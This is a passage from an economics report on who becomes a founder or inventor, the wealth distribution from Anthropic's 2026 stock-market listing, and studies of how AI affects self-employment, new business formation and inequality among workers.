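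In the model that Green and colleagues built to match these results, the effect of a subsidy depends on which innovations it encourages. Workers benefit when it helps firms improve their existing products, but most are worse off when it helps newcomers take over other firms' markets. High earners would give up several percent of their yearly spending to avoid the second kind of subsidy, while lower-paid workers often gain from it because they have less to lose and a better chance of finding a job that suits them. The evidence for the model comes from patents by listed companies, so it does not directly show how much damage an unlisted start-up does.

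### Who becomes a founder or an inventor

The comparisons of American localities left it uncertain whether start-ups help poorer people reach the top, and they did not show who started the firms. *Transformative and Subsistence Entrepreneurs* (Akcigit, Alp and colleagues, 2025) shows who founded firms in Denmark between 2001 and 2013 by linking IQ scores, schooling and parents' occupations to the firms. Two parts of the Federal Reserve published versions of this study.

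Akcigit and colleagues call founders "transformative" if they hire at least one worker in an occupation where people often file patents. About 17% of founders qualify, and the researchers call the rest "subsistence" entrepreneurs. The definition identifies founders who meant to innovate, including those who failed. Transformative founders' firms start about twice as large as subsistence founders' firms and grow more than 9% a year faster. These firms employ 13% of all staff at newly founded firms but 34% of staff at ten-year-old firms.

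Having a parent who ran a business was the best predictor of founding a firm of any kind. It raised the odds by 78%, after adjustments for schooling, IQ and parents' income. If 5 in 100 people without such a parent found a firm, about 8.5 in 100 similar people with one would. Founders overall had lower IQ scores than other people, because so many ran subsistence businesses. Among founders in the bottom tenth of IQ scores, 4% were transformative, compared with 33% in the top tenth. A college education raised the chance of becoming a transformative founder by 55%, and an IQ in the top quarter raised it by 110%.

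Parents' income made little direct difference to any of these careers, but it strongly predicted who went to college, even among people with similar scores and similarly educated parents. This is surprising because Denmark subsidises higher education generously. The financial barrier may well be higher in countries where students pay large fees. In the model that Akcigit and colleagues fitted to the data, removing this barrier increases the number of transformative founders by 7.5%, and most of the additional founders are talented people from poorer families.

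Akcigit and colleagues also compared ways of spending 0.05% of GDP. Education subsidies increased innovation by 16%, and subsidies for transformative start-ups increased it by 4%. Subsidies for all start-ups had almost no effect on innovation (0.1% in the earlier version of the paper) because most of the money went to subsistence firms.

In the United States, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families in the bottom half. Early maths scores explained only part of the gap, since richer children were still more likely to invent than poorer children who scored the same. Where children grew up also mattered. Girls were more likely to patent in a field if they grew up in an area where many women did. Bell and colleagues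 interpret this as the effect of knowing people who invent. The finding resembles the Danish result about parents who ran businesses.

Family money can also make starting a company more attractive. The one-in-four chance of $23.2 million was worth $315,000 to a founder with $1 million, but by the same formula it is worth $2.1 million to someone with $10 million. Two equally cautious people with the same idea could therefore make different choices purely because one is richer.

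Payout data leave out people who decided against founding a firm and founders who looked for venture capital but never got it. Hall and Woodward's three-quarters is therefore the failure rate among founders who had already persuaded an investor, and the rate among everyone with an idea is higher. Bell and colleagues estimated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

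That calculation assumes the extra inventors would have somewhere to work. Akcigit and colleagues tested a similar assumption by removing the financial barrier to college while holding the number of founders and firm sizes fixed. The economic growth rate rose by 6.6% (for example, from 2% a year to about 2.13%), compared with 11.1% when the number of founders could also grow.

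## A stock-market listing: Anthropic's employees and the San Francisco Bay Area

Most founders of venture-backed start-ups receive nothing for their shares, and few Danish start-up employees own any. Anthropic is at the other extreme. Seven people who had left the AI developer OpenAI founded it in San Francisco in 2021, and by the end of September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees. Its shares were sold at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), buyers paid about $93.5 billion, including for the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The previous record for a listing was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

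### Who owned the company

A US company has to publish a prospectus naming its main owners before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the first version of its prospectus. It gives no total number of shares, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated one from other figures in the filing. The company put 846.8 million shares into a new Public Benefit Fund and described them as 5% of all shares on 30 June, counting options and other promised shares as already issued. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares. The listing added 1.4 billion, and 18.4 billion shares at $83 are worth $1.52 trillion, which matches the $1.5 trillion in most press reports.

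| Holder | Shares | Value at $83 | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, after the sale | 1.66 billion | $138 billion | 9% |
| Staff options and other share awards | 2.9 billion | $235 billion | 16% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $70 billion | 5% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | $94 billion | 6% |
| Seven technology companies, in a private sale | 0.31 billion | $26 billion | 2% |
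| Everyone else, mostly earlier investors | about 11.5 billion | about $950 billion | about 63% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so any errors in them affect it. It also includes any shares that staff already own outright.

Press coverage focused on founders and staff, but outside investors own most of the company. Amazon has 14.6% of the issued shares and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together their stakes are worth about $350 billion, far more than the awards of all 5,300 employees. That gain belongs to the shareholders of Amazon and Google. If those shareholders resembled American shareholders in general, the richest 1% of households would get about $175 billion of it, and the bottom half would get less than $4 billion, or about $60 per household.

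Sound Ventures, a smaller venture investor co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, put in $435 million, and its stake is now worth about $7 billion, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. If its managers keep the usual fifth of the profit, they will share about $1.3 billion.

Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, while Amazon's and Google's shares have no general vote. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

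### Recomputing the staff total

Cameron reports from the prospectus that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At a share price of $83, the average option is worth $80.09, so the options are worth $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion. The table repeats the calculation at other share prices and adds the founders' 1.66 billion shares.

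| Share price | Staff awards | Co-founders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (last private funding round) | $166 billion | $98 billion | $264 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $235 billion | $138 billion | $373 billion |
| $88 (about the price on 20 November) | $250 billion | $146 billion | $396 billion |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $277 billion | $161 billion | $438 billion |

Press totals range from $232 billion to $433 billion, mostly because they cover different groups. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives $232 billion for staff alone at the offer price. *There are now centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives $433 billion for staff and founders at the first day's close. It also gives a total of about $350 billion after the price slipped to around $88, which is about $40 billion too low if it covers the same group. Its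 headline overstates the gain, at $430 billion "overnight" for staff. Staff and founders already held shares worth about $264 billion at the last private price, so their gain by the first day's close was nearer $174 billion.

Cameron's figures for the whole company have a similar problem. He reports a value of over $2 trillion during the first day and $1.27 trillion at the close, a fall of more than a third, although the closing price was only 13% below the opening one. At $97.17, the 18.4 billion shares were worth $1.78 trillion. The $1.27 trillion figure probably leaves out some classes of share.

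The staff total is also approximate. These awards normally include shares that employees will receive only if they stay for several more years, and former employees may hold some of the awarded shares.

### The average and the typical employee

The private-markets investment firm Hill estimated that employees other than the founders held an average of more than $44 million at the offer price, and that 598 of them held at least $100 million. Fore cites these estimates from Reuters. The broadcaster CNBC gave a more cautious count of at least 400 people with more than $100 million. None of these figures come from the prospectus, which doesn't list ordinary employees' holdings.

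The average overstates what a typical employee has. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reports that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and nearly 2,800 held more than $10 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the 5,300 employees, the median stake must be a little above $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

These counts also allow a rough estimate of how unequal the stakes are. If employees with stakes of $1 million to $10 million average $4 million, and those with $10 million to $100 million average $20 million to $40 million, the top 598 employees (11% of staff) hold 58% to 77% of the total. The Gini coefficient of the stakes is then about 0.63 to 0.73, not far below the 0.75 for wealth in the United States.

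### Why the date of hiring matters so much

Employees hired in 2023 hold stakes worth $100 million or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the staff joined in the last two years. Most of the gap between the two groups' stakes comes from the rise in the company's value across funding rounds. The table estimates what $1 million of shares received at each round's price would be worth at the listing, by multiplying that amount by the rise in the company's value since the round.

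| Date of the share grant | Company's value | $1 million of shares at the listing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.1 billion | $366 million |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $8.2 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.9 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.6 million |

These figures are upper limits because part of the rise in the company's value came from selling new shares, which does not make existing shares more valuable. The share price rose by 41% after May 2026, so the last row should be $1.4 million. The earlier rows overstate the gain by more. Even so, the shares of two engineers with the same job and the same initial grant could differ in value by a factor of 20 or 30 because one joined two years before the other. The engineer who joined earlier took a bigger risk, since in 2023 Anthropic was one of many AI companies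 that might have failed. But a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in skill or effort.

OpenAI's share sale of October 2025 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. About 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors, an average of $11 million each, at a $500 billion valuation. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell, which excluded recent hires.

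The OpenAI sellers received cash, while most of the Anthropic wealth is still on paper. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. If they had all sold the full 10% at the offer price, they would have raised $23.5 billion, more than three times the OpenAI total. The founders sold about 24 million shares, 1.4% of what they owned, for just under $2 billion.

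### Taxes

Employees receive restricted shares if they stay until a set date, and the shares are then taxed as wages. A Californian earning well over $1 million pays a little over half of each additional dollar of wages in tax: 37% in federal income tax, 2.35% for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, and 13.3% to the state. If staff received $50 billion of shares in a year, California would collect about $6.6 billion. Under state rules, roughly two-fifths of such revenue goes to schools and community colleges, so much of the money benefits children whose parents own no shares. San Francisco gets no part of the state income tax.

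The same wages would also enter the national accounts. US gross domestic income is nearly $8 trillion a quarter, so if employees received $50 billion of shares in a single quarter, the labour share would rise by about 0.6 of a percentage point. This rise would be larger than the labour share's recent annual decline, but it would not reflect any change in pay outside the company.

Founders pay a lower rate on their shares, about 37% in federal and state tax combined, and only when they sell. The $2 billion sale would produce up to about $730 million in tax. The other 98.6% of their holdings has produced no tax so far.

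### The pledge and the fund

The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, 80% of what they held before the sale is worth $112 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and the company's matching gifts at $156 billion. That figure must exclude the founders' pledge, because the pledge and the fund alone come to $182 billion. Adding the $112 billion and the $156 billion gives $268 billion, or 19% of the shares that existed before the listing. This fits the company's claim, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. About half the staff take part in the matching scheme.

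If the founders keep their promise, their final fortunes will be a fifth of the headline figures. Gifts on this scale have little precedent. But giving the shares away also avoids the tax on selling them. A founder who sells $10 million of shares pays about $3.7 million to the government, while one who donates them pays nothing and can deduct their value from other income, within limits. The founder, rather than the legislature, then chooses what the money supports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already moved 4.6 million shares, worth $382 million at the offer price, into donor-advised funds. Money in these charitable accounts cannot return to the donor, but US law sets no deadline for paying it out.

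Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) makes the 5% pledge subject to shareholders' approval and leaves any later additions to the board's discretion. The company owns the fund outright and mentions direct payments to particular groups, including workers affected by AI, as one possible use. If the fund paid out 4% of its $70 billion each year, it could give every American about $8 a year, or every Bay Area resident about $365, which is roughly a third of Alaska's 2025 dividend.

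### Spending and house prices

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, compared US counties with different levels of share ownership. They estimated that an extra dollar of share wealth raises yearly spending by about 3.2 cents, which adds jobs mainly in local services. If tax takes half of the staff's $235 billion, they would spend nearly $4 billion more a year at that rate, about 0.3% of the Bay Area's output. The increase would probably be smaller, because very rich people spend less of each extra dollar and some of the staff live in London, New York and other cities. Kwon and Sorenson's results for venture capital suggest that many of the resulting jobs would be low-paid.

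Most of the cash that Anthropic itself raised will leave the region. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the company's contracts fall due within twelve months of the end of September, nearly all for computing. Five of the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so they gain as both suppliers and owners.

Higher housing costs are the most likely way for the listing to hurt people who own no part of Anthropic. Alexander Butler, Larry Fauver and Ioannis Spyridopoulos (2019) found in *Local Economic Spillover Effects of Stock Market Listings* that jobs, businesses, consumer spending and house prices increased in the areas around US firms that went public. Firms tend to list when their industry is booming, and a boom raises house prices anyway, so the reliability of these results depends on how well the researchers allowed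 for that. Anthropic also raised hundreds of times as much as a typical listing, so although the effects should be in the same direction, their size can't be safely estimated from this study.

Suppose 5,000 homes are sold each year in a city, and 1,000 newly rich employees decide to buy. Prices have to rise until 1,000 other buyers give up or more owners sell. If prices rise 5%, the owner of a $1.5 million house gains $75,000. A tenant whose rent also rises 5%, from $3,000 a month to $3,150, loses $1,800 a year, which is 4.5% of a $40,000 salary. San Francisco limits rent rises for existing tenants in older buildings, so newcomers and people who have to move would face the higher rents first. Some of the increase may have come before November, since buyers and sellers had been expecting the listing for months.

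### Concentrated or widely shared?

Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America told Fore that the concentration of wealth from the listing is "obviously jarring" and that the rich are gaining "at the expense of everyone else". Fore also cites a calculation by the financier Steve Rattner that Anthropic's staff and founders own more than the bottom third of Americans. Many people in that third owe more than they own, and the group's combined wealth is close to zero, so the comparison is less informative than it sounds. The bottom half of households own about $4 trillion, roughly nine times as much as the staff and founders.

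The listing arguably also spread wealth unusually widely. The staff's awards are worth 70% more than the founders' shares, whereas founders often keep more than their employees do. Thousands of salaried employees became rich, and nearly everyone at the company has a stake worth more than $1 million. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", but the founders of many earlier technology companies kept a much larger share for themselves.

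Both readings are accurate, because one compares Anthropic with other companies and the other compares its staff with everyone else. Anthropic has about one employee for every 1,450 Bay Area residents. Most of the money went to people whose stakes alone put them in or near the richest 1% of Americans, so national wealth statistics would look almost the same if the seven founders owned all of it. Sharing ownership among employees narrows the gaps within a company but does little for a cleaner who works for a contractor in the same building. A share register cannot support Ivanhoe's stronger claim, that these gains come at other people's expense, because that would need evidence about workers whom Anthropic's products have replaced.

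The amounts may also shrink. The share price fell by about a fifth, from $111.50 at the opening to $88.91 at the next day's close. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the company now has to grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

Anthropic is in the news because it succeeded, so it is a bad guide to what start-up employees can expect. Suppose 1,000 start-ups have 20 employees each, all of whom accept $50,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere in return for shares. One firm makes its employees $44 million each, and the other 999 fail. The total gain is $880 million, an average of $44,000 across all 20,000 employees, which is less than each gave up in the first year.

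## Surveys, career records and field experiments on AI and starting a business

Anthropic's employees became rich by working for a company that sells AI. People who lose their jobs to automation sometimes become business owners too, but their businesses are usually much smaller. A translator who loses her job and freelances at lower pay counts as a new business owner, as does an engineer who resigns to build a software company. As with the Swedish business owners, the effect on inequality depends less on how many people start businesses than on who they are and what jobs they leave.

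### Pushed or drawn into working for yourself

Necessity entrepreneurs work for themselves because they cannot find acceptable paid work, while opportunity entrepreneurs have a job, or could get one, but expect to do better on their own. Few surveys record motives, but Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship*, describe several ways to tell the two groups apart. Researchers can ask people why they started, although the answer may depend on how the business turned out. They can count people who were previously unemployed as necessity entrepreneurs. Or they can use the business's legal form, on the grounds that people who plan to grow are more likely to set up a company than people who just need an income.

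These substitutes usually, but not always, agree in American data. A bookkeeper who hears that software will replace her might resign and start working for clients under her own name. She would count as an opportunity entrepreneur by work history, because she had a job the month before, but as a necessity entrepreneur by legal form, because she has not incorporated. This matters for the two American studies below, which follow people who move straight from a job into self-employment and classify them by legal form.

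Frank Fossen and Alina Sorgner's *Digitalization of Work and Entry into Entrepreneurship* (2021) tracks employees from one month to the next between 2011 and 2018, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey that interviews the same people several times. It separates "destructive" technology, which threatens to replace people in an occupation, from "transformative" technology, which makes them more productive. Surgeons, for example, face little destructive technology and a lot of transformative technology.

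Employees facing destructive technology were more likely to start an unincorporated business. This effect was most persistent among highly skilled people, while low-skilled people more often became unemployed. Transformative technology made employees less likely to start an unincorporated business, probably because their jobs had become worth more, but it made older employees and those with only a high school education more likely to start a company. Self-employment therefore helped mainly people with marketable skills cope with losing a job.

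*When automation hits jobs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey for January 2015 to September 2023, with 1.4 million monthly observations of private-sector employees aged 18 to 64. It measures automation risk with an index by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that gives each of 702 occupations a probability of being automated within 10 to 20 years, based partly on expert judgement.

Kim and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index goes with a 26% higher chance of becoming self-employed without a company. This is probably too high. The index in their summary statistics runs from almost 0 to 0.99 and has a standard deviation of 0.37. If they used it in that form, the 26% is the difference in that chance between an occupation that machines almost certainly cannot do and one that they almost certainly can. The last column of the table shows the effect of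 one standard deviation under that assumption.

| Change of status by the next month | Average chance | Almost no risk to almost certain automation | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 3.50% | +1.26 points | +0.46 points |
| Self-employed, no company | 0.30% | +0.078 points | +0.029 points |
| Self-employed, own company | 0.13% | no clear change | no clear change |

On either reading, about 16 more people become unemployed for each additional person who becomes self-employed. Nearly all of the extra self-employment is among men. Kim and colleagues attribute this to women being more cautious about risk, but men and women at risk of automation also do different jobs, and a lorry driver may find it easier to become self-employed than a payroll clerk.

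Occupations exposed to industrial robots show the same pattern as the index, while those exposed to AI show the reverse. On one of the two AI measures, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure is associated with a 23% lower chance of becoming self-employed without a company. On the other, the estimated fall is too uncertain to support a conclusion. One measure is based on progress since 2010 in tasks such as recognising images, and the other on patents. Both cover AI from before chatbots, so they provide little evidence about systems that can write a report or a program.

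European evidence points the other way. *Is technology fueling self-employment*, by Bachmann and Milasi, summarises a study of 31 countries between 2014 and 2019. People in occupations exposed to AI were more likely to start working alone, and also more likely to go back to a job afterwards. People in occupations exposed to automation were less likely to become self-employed. Part of the disagreement may come from the categories, because a lawyer who sets up a one-person company counts as solo self-employed in Europe but as an owner with a company in the American studies. The countries also differ in their taxes and benefits. It would be unwise to rely on either the European or the American results for the direction of AI's effect. Bachmann and Milasi share the American researchers' concern that low-paid workers are the most likely to end up working alone because they have no better option.

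### Career records before and after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people in some industries took up AI tools much faster than people in others. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, treat this as a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that affects some groups more than others. They use the public LinkedIn profiles of about 950,000 Americans and count someone as a founder if her job title includes a word such as "founder", "owner" or "CEO", unless the firm was already at least five years old when she joined.

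Yan and Zhou measure exposure to AI with a score published by Anthropic, which reflects how much people in each industry use AI. Each worker gets the average score of the industries she worked in before ChatGPT's release, and those above the median count as highly exposed. They then compare how the founding rate changed in the two groups. For example, if the rate rose by 0.3 points among highly exposed workers and 0.1 points among the others, they would attribute the 0.2-point difference to AI.

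The share of all workers with a founder's title rose by 0.17 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, from about 7.5%. Most of this rise was common to workers with high and low exposure to AI. The share rose only about 0.04 points more among highly exposed workers, and this extra rise came from people who had worked as researchers, engineers or software developers.

| Extra change in highly exposed industries | Researchers and engineers | Everyone else |
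|---|---|---|
| Share who are currently founders | +0.119 points | +0.016 points (not clear) |
| First-time founders per 100,000 people each quarter | +26 | +3 (not clear) |
| Usual number in less exposed industries | 54 | 48 |

For a researcher or engineer in an industry that uses a lot of AI, the chance of founding a first firm rose by almost half. The gain was close to zero for those with less than five years' experience, largest for those with 5 to 14 years, and slightly smaller after that. Years of experience made no difference for other workers. Some of those who had run a business before did respond, and they returned to running one about six months sooner than former founders with a research background.

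Yan and Zhou found a similar pattern after 2012, when a breakthrough in image recognition set off an earlier wave of AI. The yearly chance of founding a first firm rose by 58% for researchers in industries exposed to AI and did not change for others. They suggest that founders need both technical and general business skills, and that AI made technical experience more valuable. If they are right, AI has so far done the most to increase business founding among people who were already well paid and could afford to try.

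The size of the effect is open to doubt. Yan and Zhou assign workers to the industries they were in before ChatGPT, but the Anthropic score dates from 2026, and an industry full of ambitious engineers may have adopted AI faster because of them. When Yan and Zhou instead score each industry by what AI could do there, rather than what people there use it for, the estimates shrink and are no longer statistically clear. They think this shows that the effect depends on actual use, but we would expect the same result if the Anthropic score reflected some other feature of those industries.

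Large technology companies also began laying off thousands of engineers in late 2022. If a laid-off engineer wrote "founder" on her profile while looking for another job, her new title would look like an effect of ChatGPT in these data. The groups had similar trends beforehand, but that does not rule out an effect from layoffs in the same months.

Two further studies suggest that the new firms are small. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas within the same cities and finds that business creation grew faster where more people had AI skills, and that experienced founders there started smaller firms than before. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that the additional founders mostly work alone, and that growth-oriented ventures have not increased in proportion. Neither study assigned AI to founders at random.

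A firm that stays small can still change who gets the income. Suppose a consultant earns $200,000 a year from clients and pays an assistant $50,000, which leaves her $150,000. If she replaces the assistant with AI tools that cost $5,000 a year, she keeps $195,000. The assistant is worse off unless she finds another job as good or the same tools help her find her own clients.

### Are there 174,000 extra firms?

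The most quoted figure on AI and new firms comes from Gusto, which sells payroll software to small businesses. Its report *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that about 174,000 American businesses started in 2025 "very likely would not have existed without AI". Gusto does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports that 3% of the 1,051 founders in Gusto's survey said they would probably not have started without AI. There were 5.62 million business applications in 2025, according to official statistics, and 3.1% of that is 174,000.

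So the estimate appears to rest on the answers of about 32 people. If Gusto had drawn its founders at random, the margin of error would run from about 115,000 to 233,000. But the sample does not look random. According to Terrazas, 13% of the new businesses received money from venture capital funds or wealthy individuals. Applied to all 5.62 million applications, that would be more than 700,000 funded firms in one year, many times the number of such deals in the United States. Founders with outside money seem heavily overrepresented, and they may depend on AI more or less than other founders do.

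The question is also hard to answer, because founders have to guess what they would have done without ChatGPT and nobody can check their guesses. A survey of people who started a business also misses freelance illustrators and copywriters who gave up, or never began, because clients now use AI. Even if every answer were accurate, 174,000 would be a gross figure, and the net figure could be much lower.

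The survey's other answers are less striking and probably more reliable, because they concern things people did. Sixty per cent of founders used AI to help start their business, twice the share two years earlier, and half said it made the process much faster or cheaper. Terrazas concludes that AI mostly speeds up founders who would have started anyway. Men were more likely than women to have used it (64% against 56%) and nearly twice as likely to call it essential. Few founders gave losing a job as a motive. The share was highest, at 10%, among those born between the mid-1960s and 1980.

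The Census Bureau's figures on business applications count requests for the tax number that a business needs to hire staff and often to open a bank account. Applying is free and many applicants never trade, so the bureau also estimates how many will be paying staff within four quarters.

| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business applications | 5.21 million | 5.62 million | +415,000 |
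| Of these, firms expected to have staff within a year | 320,000 | 349,000 | +30,000 |

The application counts come from FRED's *Business Applications* (2026), and the expected employer counts are sums of the monthly figures in FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026). Gusto's 174,000 would be about two-fifths of the rise in applications between 2024 and 2025, which is possible. But applications had already reached 5.41 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2025 total is only 4% higher.

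About 6% of applications lead to a firm with staff, so the 174,000 would probably produce roughly 11,000 employers. The expected number of new employers in 2025 was only about 5% higher than in 2005, when the country had far fewer people.

Recent U.S. figures fit the idea that AI mainly adds one-person businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) reports 534,947 applications in September 2026, 14% above the monthly average for 2025. Yet the bureau projected that only 29,022 of them would become employers, almost exactly the 2025 average. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) shows that only 7% of that month's applicants gave a date on which they planned to start paying wages. The bureau revises its projections as it learns which applicants hired, and in January 2026 it took applications for internet sales out of the group it considers likely to hire.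 None of these figures records whether an applicant used AI, so a rise in online selling for other reasons would look the same.

Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* reports from the company's payroll data that start-ups founded in 2024 in industries suited to AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. However, Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* compares 1,593 customers that used AI with 669 that knew about it but did not use it, and finds that the users hired faster. This does not show that AI caused the faster hiring, because a business that is already growing needs more staff and has money to try new software.

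### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

A field experiment avoids this problem by deciding at random who gets AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners across Kenya in 2023. They gave 322 of them an AI adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the owners could message on WhatsApp. One owner asked it how to refuse customers who wanted coffee on credit, and another asked how to stop stock from disappearing. The other 318 owners formed a comparison group. The 640 owners were 26 years old on average, and most sold food or clothes, farmed, or offered computer services. Their average profit was about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $140) a month.

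Otis and colleagues surveyed owners about their sales and profits three times before some of them received the AI adviser and four times in the following months. Average monthly profit rose by 37% among owners with the adviser and 28% among those without it, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with AI. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Otis and colleagues could not show any average effect on sales or profits.

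The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Owners performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above it may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain, which falls just short of the usual standard of significance, but the difference between the two groups is statistically clear. If a weak business makes 10,000 shillings a month and a strong one makes 30,000, these effects would widen the ratio from 3 to 1 to almost 4 to 1.

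Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. For example, the adviser might suggest that the owner of a games café cut prices and rent out new accessories. Cutting prices is easy but may only lose money, while the accessories may bring in customers. An owner with good judgement picks the useful suggestion, and that judgement is probably why her business was already doing well.

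The trial has some limits. More than a third of the owners, including those in the comparison group, already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the trial tested easier access to AI rather than AI against no AI. It followed the businesses for only about two months after the adviser arrived, and a new product or a better location may take longer to raise profits. The owners reported their own profits. A food seller who gained 15% may have taken customers from a nearby stall outside the study, whose loss nobody recorded. GPT-4 was also much weaker than the systems available in 2026. Better advice might help weaker owners more because it would include fewer bad suggestions, but they would still have to choose which advice to follow.

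### Why gaps can narrow in a trial and widen outside it

Most experiments with AI, unlike the Kenyan one, find that weaker workers gain most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies of generative AI. Weaker workers gained most in seven of them, which covered legal work, coding, consulting, writing, advertising copy, customer support and taxi driving. Stronger workers gained most in the other three, on running a business, analysing investments and debating. Benzell and Myers built a model to test whether such results imply that AI will narrow income gaps in most occupations.

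In the model, each worker does two tasks, and her output is the square root of the product of her skills at the two tasks. She hands a task to AI only if AI does it better than she does. Suppose two people in an agency both write reports and deal with clients. The weaker one has a writing skill of 1 and a client skill of 4, so her output is 2. The stronger one has a writing skill of 4 and a client skill of 9, so her output is 6. The agency then buys AI that can write but not deal with clients.

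| AI's writing skill | Output of weaker worker | Output of stronger worker | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |

An experiment run when AI's skill was 4 would correctly find that AI halved the difference between the workers. But once AI writes better than both of them, the difference depends only on their client skills. Each improvement in AI makes those skills worth more, so the difference eventually exceeds its original size.

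Benzell and Myers mostly measure inequality by this difference. The choice matters because the ratio in the table falls to 1.5 and stays there, and a Gini coefficient would also fall and then level off, since it depends on proportions. The ratio can rise again only if the tasks are harder to substitute for each other. For example, if each worker's output were the lower of her two skills, both workers would produce 4 when AI reached 4, but when it reached 9 the stronger worker would produce more than twice as much as the weaker one.

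The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose instead that the weaker worker is the better writer, with a writing skill of 4 and a client skill of 1, and the stronger has 1 and 9. Their outputs are 2 and 3. AI with a writing skill of 4 does nothing for the weaker worker and doubles the stronger one's output to 6, so it widens the gap between them, although the same software narrowed the gap in the earlier example.

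In the population as a whole, people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test, in a sample of 1,618 people. That may be why most trials so far have found that AI narrows the gaps between workers, since AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best. But social and manual skills tend to be negatively correlated. Mental skills may also be negatively correlated within a single firm, because a firm hires people of similar overall ability, so someone who is better at one thing is often worse at another. The results of a trial in one firm may therefore not hold across its industry.

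Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the model does not fit the Kenyan trial. In the model, workers use AI only when it helps them, but the weaker Kenyan owners took advice that left them worse off.

Trials also keep the workers and their jobs fixed, while employers outside a trial can change both. Suppose a call centre has ten agents. Five handle 20 calls a day and earn $40,000, and five handle 30 and earn $60,000. AI raises the weaker agents to 30 calls and the stronger ones to 33, so a trial would find that the gap in daily calls shrank from 10 to 3. But the centre still gets only 250 calls a day, and eight agents can now answer them. It lets two of the weaker agents go and pays the rest $50,000 each, since they now do nearly the same work.

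The remaining agents all earn the same. Among the original ten, the Gini coefficient has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 if the two who left have not found work. The wage bill has fallen by $100,000, and whatever is left after paying for the software goes to the centre's owner, who is not included in the comparison. If cheaper service brought in enough extra calls, the centre could keep all ten agents. A trial of a few months cannot show whether the centre will cut jobs or keep everyone.

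## Comparisons between countries: Israel, Sweden and Estonia

Comparing countries can reveal effects that studies of a single firm or city leave out. A trial in a call centre, for example, can miss the agents who lose their jobs afterwards, but a national income survey includes them, along with their benefits and their spouses' pay. It is hard to find countries where start-ups are large enough to affect national figures. Israel is the clearest case, and Sweden and Estonia have also produced many large start-ups for their size.

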